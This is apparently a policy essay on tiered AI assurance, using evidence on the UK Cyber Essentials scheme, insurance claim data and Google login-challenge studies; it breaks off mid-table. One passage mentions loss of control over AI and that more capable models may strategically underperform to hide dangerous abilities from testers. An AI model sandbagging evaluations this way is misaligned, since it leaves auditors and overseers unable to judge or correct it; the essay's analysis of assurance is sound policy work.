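# Can one tiered AI assurance scheme cover both routine harms and catastrophic risks? Lessons from baseline cyber security schemes

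## Baseline schemes, tiers and the two kinds of risk

A baseline cyber security scheme sets the same short list of basic controls for many organisations and usually certifies those that meet it. The British government launched its baseline scheme, Cyber Essentials, in June 2014. A tiered scheme has several levels, and each higher level brings stricter requirements, stricter checking, or both. Cyber Essentials has two levels, so it is also a very small tiered scheme.

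Similar plans exist for artificial intelligence. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, took public comments on AI accountability, one respondent suggested a "baseline plus" approach, in which every model and application would meet a minimum standard of assurance and riskier ones would carry further obligations. NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) supports tiers. AI systems range from customer service chatbots to models that might help somebody make a weapon, so it makes sense to put more effort into assuring some than others. It is much less obvious that the same set of tiers should cover both.

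### What assurance consists of

Assurance means checking a claim about a system or organisation and telling others how far they can rely on it. The word comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). *A Guide for Prescribing Assurance and Related Services* (2021), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), lists five elements of assurance: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written conclusion.

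A payroll company that holds the bank details of its clients' staff might claim that it installs security updates promptly. A standard defines "promptly" in a way an outsider can check, such as within fourteen days. The evidence might be the company's update records or a scan of its computers. An assessor compares the evidence with the standard, and a client who has never seen the company's machines relies on the result.

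If any part is missing, the client has much less basis for a judgement. Two assessors with no standard could read the same records and disagree about whether three weeks is prompt, which is why the UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, calls for a standard with relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable criteria. It also requires an intended user other than the party responsible for the information, although a company's board can be that user when its managers run the operation being assessed.

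*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), divides assurance into an information problem (weighing the evidence reliably) and a communication problem (passing it on at the right level of detail). A certificate mainly addresses the communication problem. It summarises the evidence in a badge that a client can read quickly, but the client can't see what the badge leaves out.

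### Cyber Essentials and its certificate

The controls in Cyber Essentials came from investigations by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, into attacks on several large organisations. Chris Ensor of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which now oversees the scheme, recalls in the NCSC brochure *Cyber Essentials* that capable attackers had got in with techniques "far from cutting edge", and that one or more of just five controls would have stopped them getting further. Outside experts proposed many additions. The team assessed each one against a single threat, an attack from the internet using publicly known tools, and kept to five controls, partly because a longer list would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to join.

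The current requirements, in the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) standard, are quite specific:

| Control | Purpose | An example of what an organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Filter traffic between the internet and the organisation's devices | Block unauthenticated inbound connections by default |
| Secure configuration | Remove the weak points in factory settings | Change default passwords and remove unnecessary accounts and software |
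| Security updates | Close known flaws | Install fixes for critical or high-risk flaws within 14 days of release |
| Access control | Give each user only the access the job needs | Use multi-factor authentication, a further proof of identity such as a code or a security key, on cloud services |
| Malware protection | Stop malicious software from running | Run anti-malware software, or allow only approved applications |

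The basic level is a verified self-assessment. An organisation answers a questionnaire about its own systems, a board member or equivalent signs the answers, and an outside assessor marks them. The assessor may ask for supporting evidence but runs no technical tests. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* web page gives a starting price of £320 plus VAT. Small and medium-sized firms can now get a 75% discount, announced in DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026).

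Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same five controls and adds independent testing. The April 2025 edition of the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Plus Test Specification v3.2* has the assessor scan the organisation's internet addresses from outside and look for missing updates on a sample of devices. The assessor also checks whether malware protection works, for example by emailing test files to staff, and whether administrators use separate accounts for administrative work. A single failure normally fails the whole assessment. The NCSC counted 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates issued in the year to March 2025, so most people who rely on a certificate are relying on an organisation's own account of its security, which an assessor accepted.

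A basic certificate shows that, on the day of assessment, an outside assessor judged the holder's description of its systems to meet the five controls. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2014) compares this to the MoT, the roadworthiness test for British cars, where a pass is little evidence of the state of the brakes six months later. Holders must recertify at least once a year.

The certificate can also cover less than a client might expect. An organisation may certify only a separately managed part of its network if it can justify to the assessor why it left out the rest. The NCSC recommends backups but does not require them, even though they help a firm recover from ransomware. Custom-built components of web applications are out of scope, so a retailer with a valid certificate may still have a serious vulnerability in the online shop that a contractor wrote for it. The UK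 government said from the start that it had not designed the scheme for more advanced, targeted attacks.

All of this is residual risk, the risk that remains after the required controls are in place. Every scheme leaves some, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, leaves that decision to each organisation, whereas under Cyber Essentials the government made it once for everybody. *The reality of cyber risk*, published by IASME, the company that delivers Cyber Essentials for the NCSC, presents this as a strength for government contracts, since the government owns the data and does not want its safety to depend on how cautious each supplier is.

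### Stronger controls and stronger checking

A higher tier can require stronger controls, or it can give other people more confidence that the controls are in place. People often conflate the two when they discuss "higher assurance".

A ten-person law firm might report on its questionnaire that staff log in to their email with a password and a code sent by text message. The scheme could then send an assessor to watch a sample of staff log in. If the firm had told the truth, its clients would have much better grounds for believing it, but its email would be no harder to break into. Alternatively, the scheme could leave the questionnaire process alone and require passkeys, a passwordless form of login that the NCSC prefers. This would better protect an honest firm, but its clients would know no more than before about whether it was honest.

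Cyber Essentials has strengthened its checking and, separately, raised its pass mark. The Plus tier changes only the checking. Its first test checks whether an opportunist on the internet can get in with typical low-skill methods, so a Plus certificate gives firmer evidence about the same modest threat. In April 2026 the scheme raised the pass mark without changing the method of checking. Multi-factor authentication on cloud services was already mandatory, but under the change described in IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025), an organisation that leaves it off where it is available now fails automatically.

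The same gap appears in proposals for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models, notes that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Its four AI Assurance Levels grade the confidence an audit can support, so the top level does not mean "very safe". A designer who gives a tier a single number should say whether it measures confidence in the audit's conclusions or the quality of the safeguards.

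### Commodity and targeted attacks

A commodity attack uses widely available tools against whoever happens to be vulnerable. When the government launched Cyber Essentials, it gave CryptoLocker as an example of a common threat (WiredGov, *New scheme to help businesses defend against cyber threats goes live*, 2014). CryptoLocker was ransomware that encrypted victims' files so that the criminals behind it could demand payment to unlock them.

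In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular victim, may spend months preparing, and adapts when a defence blocks them. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) includes a case study of a spear-phishing attack (a deceptive email aimed at a particular person) on a system administrator. Administrators are valuable targets because an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can use its privileges to reach other machines.

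The NCSC treats the choice of victim and the choice of tool separately, though. Commodity tools are openly available and fairly simple to use. Attackers develop bespoke tools for a specific purpose, and these may exploit flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Attackers with a chosen victim generally try commodity tools first, so basic controls can disrupt the early stages of a targeted attack. These controls offer much less protection against an attacker with the money and patience to build bespoke tools, and the NCSC says such an attacker can bypass controls like those in Cyber Essentials.

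### Routine harms and catastrophic risks

AI risks also divide into common and rare ones. Routine deployment harms, such as wrong advice, leaked data and unfair decisions, come from ordinary use of an AI system and happen often enough to be counted. Suppose a lender uses an AI model to screen loan applications, and the model turns down women more often than men with the same finances. Each refusal is small in public policy terms, though it may matter a great deal to the applicant. Because the lender has thousands of decisions on file, an auditor can compare the applications with the model's decisions, measure the gap between men and women, and measure it again after the lender has tried to fix it.

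A catastrophic risk is a small or unknown chance of very large harm, such as mass casualties or loss of human control over an AI system. For example, a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) might give a person with little training enough help to make and release a dangerous pathogen. An auditor can test whether the model provides such help, but estimating the probability of an epidemic from the test result requires judgement because there is no large record of such releases.

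The two cases also call for different triggers, the tests that put a system or company into a tier. The lender's model deserves attention because of what the lender uses it for, and the frontier model because of what it can do, whoever uses it. Some of NTIA's commenters wanted extra scrutiny for systems that affect people's safety or rights, and others wanted it for highly capable models. An agency can support both approaches as "tiers" without having settled whether they form one scale.

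### How far the comparison carries

The comparison with cyber security works best for how losses are distributed. The NCSC puts the number of cyber crimes against UK businesses at 8.58 million in a year and describes most attacks as basic, while the rarer targeted attacks often do more damage. AI plausibly follows the same pattern, with many small harms and, if things go badly, a very few enormous ones. In both fields, a cheap baseline for all firms suits the small harms. It would be unreasonable to make every firm with a chatbot pay for the multi-year audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for its higher levels, which are loosely estimated to cost several million dollars a year.

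One reason for doubt is that an AI catastrophe can happen without an attacker. Cyber Essentials assumes that someone on the internet is trying to get in, and each control obstructs that person. The pathogen case also involves an attacker, but loss of control does not require one, because a system could pursue ends that neither its developer nor its users wanted. Loss of control is also harder to test for. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that more capable systems will be more likely to underperform strategically, which could hide a dangerous ability from testers. Cyber Essentials assessors don't have this problem, since a laptop with missing updates looks the same whether or not it is being scanned.

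The other reason is that the developer and the deployer of an AI system are often different firms. Cyber Essentials mostly certifies the organisation that can fix the fault. This is already less true of cloud services, because a firm that rents its email online depends on the provider for updates. The NCSC therefore holds the firm responsible for every control and makes it confirm that the provider has committed to its share. A similar clause may not help our lender much, because the lender did not train the model, cannot easily change how it behaves, and may never learn how the developer tested it.

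*Frontier AI Auditing* covers only developers, on the grounds that they control a system's basic capabilities and behaviour, and it treats an audit of a downstream firm as fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. A payroll company can move up from Cyber Essentials to Cyber Essentials Plus by undergoing more tests, but the lender could pass every check within its power and still not reach the top tier of an AI scheme, because that tier would also require an audit of another company's model.

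What do baseline schemes achieve, and against which attackers? Can one tiered scheme cover both the lender's refusals and the developer's pathogen risk, or does each need a separate regime with its own rules, enforcer and set of firms that must comply?

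## Measuring what a baseline cyber scheme prevents

An ideal evaluation of Cyber Essentials would compare the attacks that certified organisations suffer with those they would have suffered without certification. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers and officials have used substitutes such as published software flaws, reconstructed breaches and insurance claims. Their headline figures for what the scheme or its controls prevent range from 38% to 99%, and much of that spread arises because they counted different things.

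### Software flaws in four small firms

In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues (2019) randomly selected 200 of the 10,488 vulnerabilities (flaws in software and hardware that attackers exploit) that a public catalogue had listed over two years. They then worked out which ones affected four real firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business. They reviewed each firm's network and settings and conducted interviews, but did not try to break in, because small firms rarely have a spare system to test on. Two researchers independently judged whether the five Cyber Essentials controls would deal with each flaw.

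Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 affected at least one firm. The controls would have fully dealt with 95 of these (69.3%), partly dealt with 40 (29.2%), and done nothing about the other 2. The share fully dealt with varied only from 62% to 72% between firms, even though the web developer had to keep many versions of many browsers to test clients' sites and the hotel let guests connect their own devices.

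The scheme helped only partly because, in 38 of the 40 cases, the firm depended on the product's maker to release a fix. A firm that installs updates promptly is safe from such a flaw once the fix exists, but exposed until then. In the 2 hopeless cases, the flaw was built into the product and nobody could repair it, so the only remedy was to replace the product.

Even if the controls close two thirds of flaws, they may not stop two thirds of attacks. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, point out that attackers choose which flaws to use, and that only about 5% of known vulnerabilities ever see use in real attacks. If that held for the 137, about seven would matter and the other 130 would be irrelevant. The random sample could mislead in either direction. Attackers may favour well-known flaws that already have fixes, which prompt updating would close, or they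 may favour new ones that nobody can fix yet. (Woods and Seymour wrongly describe the four firms as hypothetical, but this objection does not depend on that.)

The other big assumption is that each firm applied the controls almost perfectly, which Such and colleagues acknowledge a certified firm may not do. They also left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. Their margin of error of 6.9 percentage points covers only the random sampling of vulnerabilities, not the choice of firms, although a wider survey of 20 small firms suggested that the four were fairly typical. So the 69% is an estimate of the share of software flaws the controls would close at a small firm that follows them almost perfectly. The UK government sponsored the work.

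### How 69% became 99%

In October 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published an evaluation of the scheme by the consultancy Pye Tait. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) found that the controls mitigated 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities.

The 99% figure comes from a 2015 technical report on the same research project. According to *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), that report found that the controls mitigated 131 of the 200 vulnerabilities, or about 66%. The 99% must therefore include flaws that the controls only partly address. Adding the mitigated and partly mitigated flaws in the 2019 figures gives 135 of 137, or 98.5%.

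The body of the evaluation separates full from partial mitigation, but the summary does not. The body also attributes the result to 20 firms, although the researchers had assessed only four. In its discussion of value for money, DSIT credits the government with choosing controls that "stop up to 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities". A buyer who reads this could reasonably conclude that a certified supplier is almost immune to attack from the internet. But the researchers found that a supplier with near-perfect compliance would be fully protected against only about two thirds of the flaws that affect it, and would have to wait for someone else to fix most of the rest.

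DSIT adds that none of the vulnerabilities were mitigated without the controls. This compares certified ​firms with one that never installs updates and has no malware protection, which is not typical. In a 2023 government survey that DSIT cites, 20% of businesses said they had controls in all five areas, far more than had a certificate.

### Reconstructed breaches

Badva and colleagues started from attacks that had succeeded. A managed security company gave them reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. Awais Rashid co-wrote both this study and the one on software flaws.

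For each incident, the researchers drew a fault tree. The final damage is at the top, and the events that led to it are below, down to steps that need no further explanation. An "and" joins events that all had to happen, and an "or" joins events where any one would have been enough. The researchers marked each link that a security control could have broken. Some links needed only the five Cyber Essentials controls to break them, some needed a control from outside the scheme, and some needed both. The outside controls were staff education, logging and monitoring, written policies, encryption and backups.

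One tree describes an attack with the Black Basta ransomware. Its three branches cover how the attackers got into the network, spread through it, and finally encrypted data and shut down servers. At the bottom of the first branch, the attackers abused an ordinary Windows utility, which secure configuration would have prevented. The same branch includes the possibility that the malware arrived in a phishing email, so the researchers also called for teaching staff not to click on suspicious links.

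Trees like this one show why the study has two different headline results. Across the whole initial intrusion, the five controls alone would have stopped 17 of the 45 attacks, and the other 28 also needed additional controls. At the earliest steps of the intrusion, the five controls alone would have stopped 25 attacks, a combination of the five and additional controls would have stopped another 19, and an additional control alone would have stopped the last one. In the Black Basta case, secure configuration alone stops the earliest step, but covering the whole intrusion also requires staff education.

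The figure of 25 is more useful for commodity attacks, because an opportunist who fails at the first step will probably move on. The figure of 17 is more useful for targeted attacks, where it also matters whether the controls cover the rest of the intrusion.

The results also vary sharply by type of attack, which the totals don't show. In the case-by-case results, the five controls alone would have stopped 12 of the 13 attacks that exploited a software vulnerability but only 1 of the 15 phishing attacks, under either way of counting. The counting method matters most for ransomware, where the controls would have stopped 2 of 9 attacks across the whole intrusion and 6 of 9 at the earliest steps. The poor result on phishing makes its absence from the earlier study by Such and colleagues look more serious, because that study tested the controls on the kind of problem they handle best.

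The two studies also rank the controls differently. Security updates contributed more than any other control in the study of software flaws, but they were relevant to only 19 of the 45 incidents in the other study, while firewalls and secure configuration were each relevant to 39. The rankings differ partly because a list of software flaws favours the control that fixes them, whereas real attackers also exploit weak settings and careless users.

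These findings do not measure the share of attacks that Cyber Essentials prevents. The sample contains only incidents in which defences failed, all from one company's clients. An attack that a firewall blocked would not have generated an incident report, so the sample should lean towards attacks that basic controls do not stop, which would make the scheme look less effective than it is. On the other hand, the researchers judged with hindsight and assumed that each control would have worked as intended. They also do not report how many of the victims were certified.

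### What certified organisations report

In its evaluation for DSIT, Pye Tait considered comparing the number of incidents at certified and uncertified organisations. It used other measures because attacks may be infrequent and organisations may be reluctant to disclose them. It surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one, then interviewed 33 of the certificate holders.

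In the survey, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. This figure measures customer satisfaction, and the sample wasn't random. IASME and more than 340 certification bodies passed the survey link on to organisations they had dealt with, and nobody knows how many received it. Most of the comparison group took part by telephone, where the response rate was 6%. Pye Tait weighted the comparison group to resemble the certificate holders in size and location but couldn't match the groups in more detail.

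Self-reported incidents might have been misleading anyway. DSIT cites earlier research by Britain Thinks in which 50% of certified organisations had noticed somebody targeting them in the past year, compared with 24% of uncertified ones. It is much more likely that certified organisations are better at noticing attacks, or are the sort of organisation that attracts more of them, than that certification doubles the number of attacks. One large non-governmental organisation told the interviewers that it had seen more incidents since certifying but that fewer were getting through.

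The interviews better show how certification could make a difference. One large business said it had 500 to 600 machines at the end of their supported life, and that nobody would have been monitoring them without Cyber Essentials. But when the survey asked certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each control if they had never certified, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. DSIT warns that organisations may be overstating what they would have done, and it is probably right. If the answers are even roughly correct, though, certification changed little at most of these organisations, however effective the controls are. A government deciding whether to promote a scheme needs to know the benefit of certification separately from the benefit of the controls.

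### Insurance claims

The most widely quoted evidence comes from insurance. A UK organisation with a turnover under £20 million that certifies its whole operation can opt in to free cyber insurance with £25,000 of cover. AIG is the insurer, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* page. Based on 2022 data, the NCSC's 2023 annual review reported that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims, a figure repeated in DSIT's evaluation.

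IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) reports that the figure had risen to 92% by September 2024. The following month, Feryal Clark, the minister for cyber security, cited the figure in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* as proof that the scheme works.

None of these sources gives the number of policies or claims behind either percentage. The comparison group is also hard to identify. DSIT describes it as organisations that have the same insurance policy but no certificate, which is puzzling because the policy comes free with certification. Anne W, writing in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* as the NCSC's head of industry assurance, says the 92% figure came from the provider of the free insurance. That provider may well sell similar cover to uncertified firms, but neither she nor DSIT explains who those firms are, how big they are or what they do.

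The government has little ability to check this. In *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said the government held no data on whether certified organisations had reported incidents, and then cited the 92% as grounds for confidence in the controls. An earlier answer on the website Parallel Parliament says the government doesn't hold the number of insurance payouts either, because the insurance is a commercial arrangement between certificate holders and IASME.

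The number of claims may be very small. About 31,300 organisations held certificates in February 2024, and 55% of certificate holders in DSIT's survey said they had taken up the insurance, which would imply roughly 17,000 policies. Woods and Seymour report a claim frequency of 0.12% across all customers at At-Bay, another cyber insurer. At that rate, 17,000 firms would make about 20 claims. An 80% reduction would leave four, and a 92% reduction would leave one or two. AIG's claim rate could be quite different because the two insurers have different customers and policies. But the improvement from 80% to 92% could still reflect a handful of claims, and people outside AIG can't rule that out without the claim counts.

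Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks. Some certificate holders told DSIT's interviewers that they already had larger policies elsewhere, and they might well claim on those instead. A firm may also forget free insurance more easily than insurance it chose to buy. Firms that buy cyber insurance separately may do so because they expect to need it. All of these would make certified organisations look safer than they are.

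### Who certifies

The biggest problem with the insurance figures is that organisations mostly choose whether to certify. Certificates are still rare among small firms. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a security vendor's analysis of government data, counts 46,245 certificates issued between July 2025 and June 2026, of which 15,185 went on to Plus. That is equivalent to about 52% of large employers and 24% of medium-sized ones, but only 7.4% of small firms and 1.4% of those with fewer than ten staff. (In 2024 The Record, a news site, put uptake at under 1% of eligible organisations. It was counting more than 5 million organisations, whereas CyberSmart counts only businesses with employees.)

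The free insurance covers organisations with a turnover under £20 million, so many of the organisations it covers are in the groups where certification is least common. If a nine-person company certifies and about 70 similar companies do not, it is probably unusual in other ways too. DSIT's survey supports this, since 26% of certificate holders also used ISO 27001, the more demanding standard, compared with 11% of organisations that had never certified.

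For example, suppose that certification has no effect, and that careful firms make 2 claims per 1,000 firms each year while careless firms make 20. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified firms are, the certified group will make 3.8 claims per 1,000 and the uncertified group 16.4. Certified firms then make 77% fewer claims only because a larger share of them are careful.

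If certification halves a firm's risk, the gap in the same example grows to 88%, which is close to the published figure. An official looking at the claims data could easily conclude that the scheme prevents nearly nine in ten attacks, when in the example it prevents half.

These rates are invented, and selection alone could produce a 92% gap only if the sorting were very strong. If the published figure is accurate, some of the gap is probably due to real protection, but that effect could be modest or very large.

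Woods and Seymour describe an apparent effect that seems to come from selection. In one industry study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does nothing to help a firm recover its files, so the likely explanation is that firms that had set it up were better prepared in general, and that some of their other preparations made it easier to refuse.

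Selection should matter less where firms have to certify. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certificate holders said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it, so they did not simply volunteer out of caution. They may still differ from other firms, since winning government work takes some organisation.

St James's Place, a large pensions and life company, asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. Its divisional director of cyber security reports in the NCSC brochure that incidents fell by around 80%. This is more persuasive than the insurance figures in one respect, because a requirement across a whole network largely removes the problem of careful firms being the ones that choose certification. But it is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so the 80% would also include the effect of any other security measures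 introduced at the same time, or of any general fall in attacks on financial firms. The brochure gives neither the number of incidents nor the dates, and the director credits "best practice" as well as the controls.

National statistics cannot show what the scheme prevents either. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, down from 50% a year earlier. That 43% is about 612,000 businesses, which implies a total of about 1.4 million. The 37,298 basic certificates issued in the year to March 2025 would cover fewer than 3% of them. Even if every certified business had gone from certain attack to complete safety, the national rate would have fallen by less than three percentage points. The seven-point drop was mainly due to fewer micro and small businesses identifying phishing attacks, which could mean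 that they received less phishing or noticed less of it.

### Which controls matter, and how well firms apply them

Woods and Seymour avoid some of these problems by asking which controls are associated with fewer losses, rather than whether one certificate is. They collected 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. Each study had to cover real organisations facing real attackers and relate specific security measures to an outcome the organisation would care about. The studies' measurements differed too much to pool, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

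The strongest predictor was attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider could try to get in. A firm can reduce it by closing unused network ports, removing software and simplifying its systems. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, firms that "hardened" their systems in this way were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next best control. But some of the attack surface comes from being a large organisation, and no control will remove it. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains each managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

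The speed of installing security updates ranked second. Policyholders of the insurer Coalition with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely. The top two measures both have counterparts in Cyber Essentials, under secure configuration, firewalls and security updates. This overlap is probably the best evidence that the scheme's controls are sensible.

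Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication reduced an individual account's risk of takeover by 99%. But in Marsh's data on whole organisations, it had the smallest effect of the eleven controls tested, a factor of 1.44. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms apply it inconsistently. A company might require a code for its main email system but forget an old remote login page, which an attacker could then use. Marsh's clients may also be larger firms that face more capable attackers.

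From this and similar results, Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and argue that governments are unlikely to reduce risk by requiring specific controls. Their objection seems too strong when applied to Cyber Essentials, which sets how quickly firms must install critical updates. It is more convincing when applied to the annual questionnaire, since firms have to keep updating promptly all year.

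None of the 18 studies in the review was a randomised trial, so the selection problem applies to each control as well as to certificates. Researchers also tended to study what they could see from outside a firm, which favours findings about internet-facing systems over those about, for example, staff training. One of the review's two authors worked at a cyber insurer and the other was affiliated with it, and companies rarely publish unflattering studies of their own products. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the top results favour tedious housekeeping, which is difficult to sell.

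There is less evidence about other baseline schemes. Such and colleagues suggest that their results may partly carry over to official guides for small firms in the United States, Belgium and France, which share most of the same controls. The closest thing to a direct test in Woods and Seymour's review is a survey of Israeli firms by Gandal and colleagues (2023). It covered six easy measures: strong passwords, regular updates, two-factor authentication, threat-detection software on individual devices, encryption, and avoiding unsupported software. Firms with all six had a victimisation rate of 42%, compared with 80% for other firms. This reduction of about half is well short of the 92% in the insurance data, although the two studies measured different outcomes. The firms reported their own controls and attacks, so part of this gap, too, could be due to how careful the firms were in general.

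### Settling the size of the effect

Pye Tait considered following organisations from before they certified until at least a year afterwards, but chose to compare certified and uncertified organisations instead, partly because this was quicker. A before-and-after study would help, but firms often certify when other things are changing, such as when they hire an IT manager or win a big contract, and those changes could also affect the results. The free insurance can't provide the "before" data, since it only starts when a firm certifies. Comparing firms that narrowly passed with firms that narrowly failed would also tell us little, because so few fail (1.1%, according to the NCSC).

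A randomised trial would deal with selection bias. The government has already paid for 554 small organisations in vulnerable sectors to get help with Cyber Essentials Plus. If a future round attracts more applicants than it can fund, officials could choose recipients by lottery and track both the winners and the losers. Some losers would certify at their own expense and some winners would drop out. The analysis should still compare all the winners with all the losers, because careful firms are more likely to certify and comparing firms by certification would bring the bias back.

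The size of the trial would depend largely on the outcome it measured. If 0.12% of firms make an insurance claim each year, researchers would need about 39,000 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate. They would need only about 200 in each group to detect the same drop in something that happens to 20% of firms a year, such as a malware infection or a stolen account. Infections matter less than financial losses, because a firm may clean up an infected laptop before any harm results. A sensible trial would therefore use infections as the main outcome and also record losses. The researchers would also need to install the same monitoring in both groups, since certified firms seem to notice more attacks.

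Large buyers could run a version of this at little extra cost. A company that is about to require certification from 2,800 suppliers can't process them all at once anyway. If it randomised the order, the suppliers still waiting would be a fair comparison group for those already certified. An AI baseline scheme could phase in its members the same way if its designers planned for this before launch.

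In the meantime, AIG and IASME could publish the number of policies and claims for certified and uncertified firms, broken down by firm size and industry. This would show how many claims the 92% figure is based on, though it would not remove the selection problem.

A trial could also include a third group that receives Cyber Essentials Plus. The existing figures don't show whether independent testing prevents any attacks that self-assessment would not, and that extra protection is the main thing a buyer pays for when it asks suppliers to move up a tier.

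## Finding where baseline protection stops

The evidence on baseline schemes mostly leaves out targeted attacks. Such and colleagues excluded them, and a count of insurance claims does not separate firms that an attacker singled out from firms that happened to be vulnerable. Google has better evidence because it can observe bots, bulk phishers and targeted attackers facing the same controls at the same login page, including the attempts that fail.

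### Three kinds of attacker at one login page

When someone signs in to a Google account from an unfamiliar device or country, Google may issue a login challenge, which is a request for further proof of identity. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined known hijacking attempts from early 2018 to see which challenge each attacker faced and whether they passed it. The data covered 300,000 challenges to bots trying leaked or guessed passwords, 50,867 to criminals who had phished passwords in bulk, and 453 to attackers who had targeted specific accounts, 214 in total.

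Three of the controls matter most here. With an SMS code, the user types in a code received by text message. With an on-device prompt, the user taps "Yes" on their phone. A security key is a small device that the user connects to the computer. The table shows the share of challenges that attackers failed, with margins of error in percentage points.

| Control | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
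|---|---|---|---|
| SMS code | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| On-device prompt | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Both of 2 attacks |

A bot usually has only a password, so any check that needs the owner's phone stops it. A phisher can build a fake Google page that asks for both the password and the code from the phone, then passes the code to the real site before it expires. Targeted attackers use the same method more carefully, and Google's *New research* (2019) describes emails that impersonated the victim's relatives, colleagues or government officials.

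Prompts probably do better than SMS codes because they show the owner the type and location of the device signing in. Attackers may also trick a phone company into handing over the victim's number, which gets them the code but not the prompt. A security key checks the web address, so it does not work on a fake page.

The margins of error imply that the 453 targeted challenges included roughly 270 SMS codes and 120 prompts. That is enough to show that SMS codes work less well against targeted attackers than against bulk phishers, because a drop from 96% to 76% is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence on prompts is weaker, and their true success rate could be close to 80%. The margins also understate the uncertainty, because the same attacker often faced several challenges on the same account.

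The perfect score for security keys rests on only about 15 challenges to bots, 12 to phishers and 2 to targeted attackers. Google adds that no user who relied exclusively on keys fell victim to targeted phishing during its investigation, but it does not say how many such users there were. These data are consistent with keys being trustworthy, but the good reason to trust them is how they work.

Other features of the study probably make the controls look more effective than they are. Google could only include attacks it had detected, so the most careful attackers may be missing. Some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked, not trying to pass the challenge. Doerfler and colleagues also count a challenge as a success for the control when the attacker skips it to look for an easier one. Targeted attackers skipped 43% of prompts but only 12% of SMS codes. Excluding skipped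 challenges, they passed about 18% of prompts and 27% of SMS codes, so prompts still look better, but by a smaller margin.

### Why a chosen victim is harder to protect

The 76% is a rate per challenge, and a targeted attacker can try again. In the Google data, successful targeted attacks involved one to nine challenges, and unsuccessful attackers faced one to twelve before giving up. If each attempt against an SMS code had an independent 24% chance of success, an attacker would have a 56% chance of getting in within three attempts and 75% within five.

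Real attempts are not independent. A victim who spots the first fake email may be suspicious of the second, but the attacker may also learn from the first failure. Some attackers are paid to persist. Google describes "hack for hire" groups that charge around $750 to break into a single account and keep trying for more than a month. *Hack for Hire*, by Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues, attributes the threat from targeted attacks to their customisation and effort. A bot's operator has no reason to spend a month on one account when there are millions of others to try.

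A determined attacker can also use flaws that nobody else knows about, and installing updates promptly won't fix those. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary published by the London defence think tank RUSI, puts the price of an exploit for an unknown browser flaw at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. It also cites research by RAND, an American research institute, in which such exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after somebody privately discovered them. Using one against random small firms would be a waste, since each use risks exposing the flaw and prompting a fix.

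Other routes avoid the victim's own defences. A supplier may have weaker security than its customer, or the customer may depend on it so heavily that attacking the supplier is enough to cause harm. In 2024 the NCSC highlighted a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, that had a significant impact on citizens. Criminals carried out that attack for money, but a hostile state could exploit the same dependence, and a hospital cannot remove it by getting certified. Attackers may also deceive an employee into running their software or handing over a password, which requires no technical flaw.

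### Counting attacks and counting losses

A control that does slightly worse against rare attackers can fail to prevent most of the damage. Suppose a group of firms faces 10,000 attempts to break into its accounts in a year: 9,000 by bots, 990 by bulk phishers and 10 by targeted attackers. Without a further control, every attempt would succeed. Each successful targeted attack costs £5 million, and every other successful attack costs £5,000. These numbers are invented, but the success rates for the two controls come from the Google study.

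| | No control | SMS codes | On-device prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful bot attacks | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful bulk phishing attacks | 990 | 39.6 | 9.9 |
| Successful targeted attacks | 10 | 2.4 | 1 |
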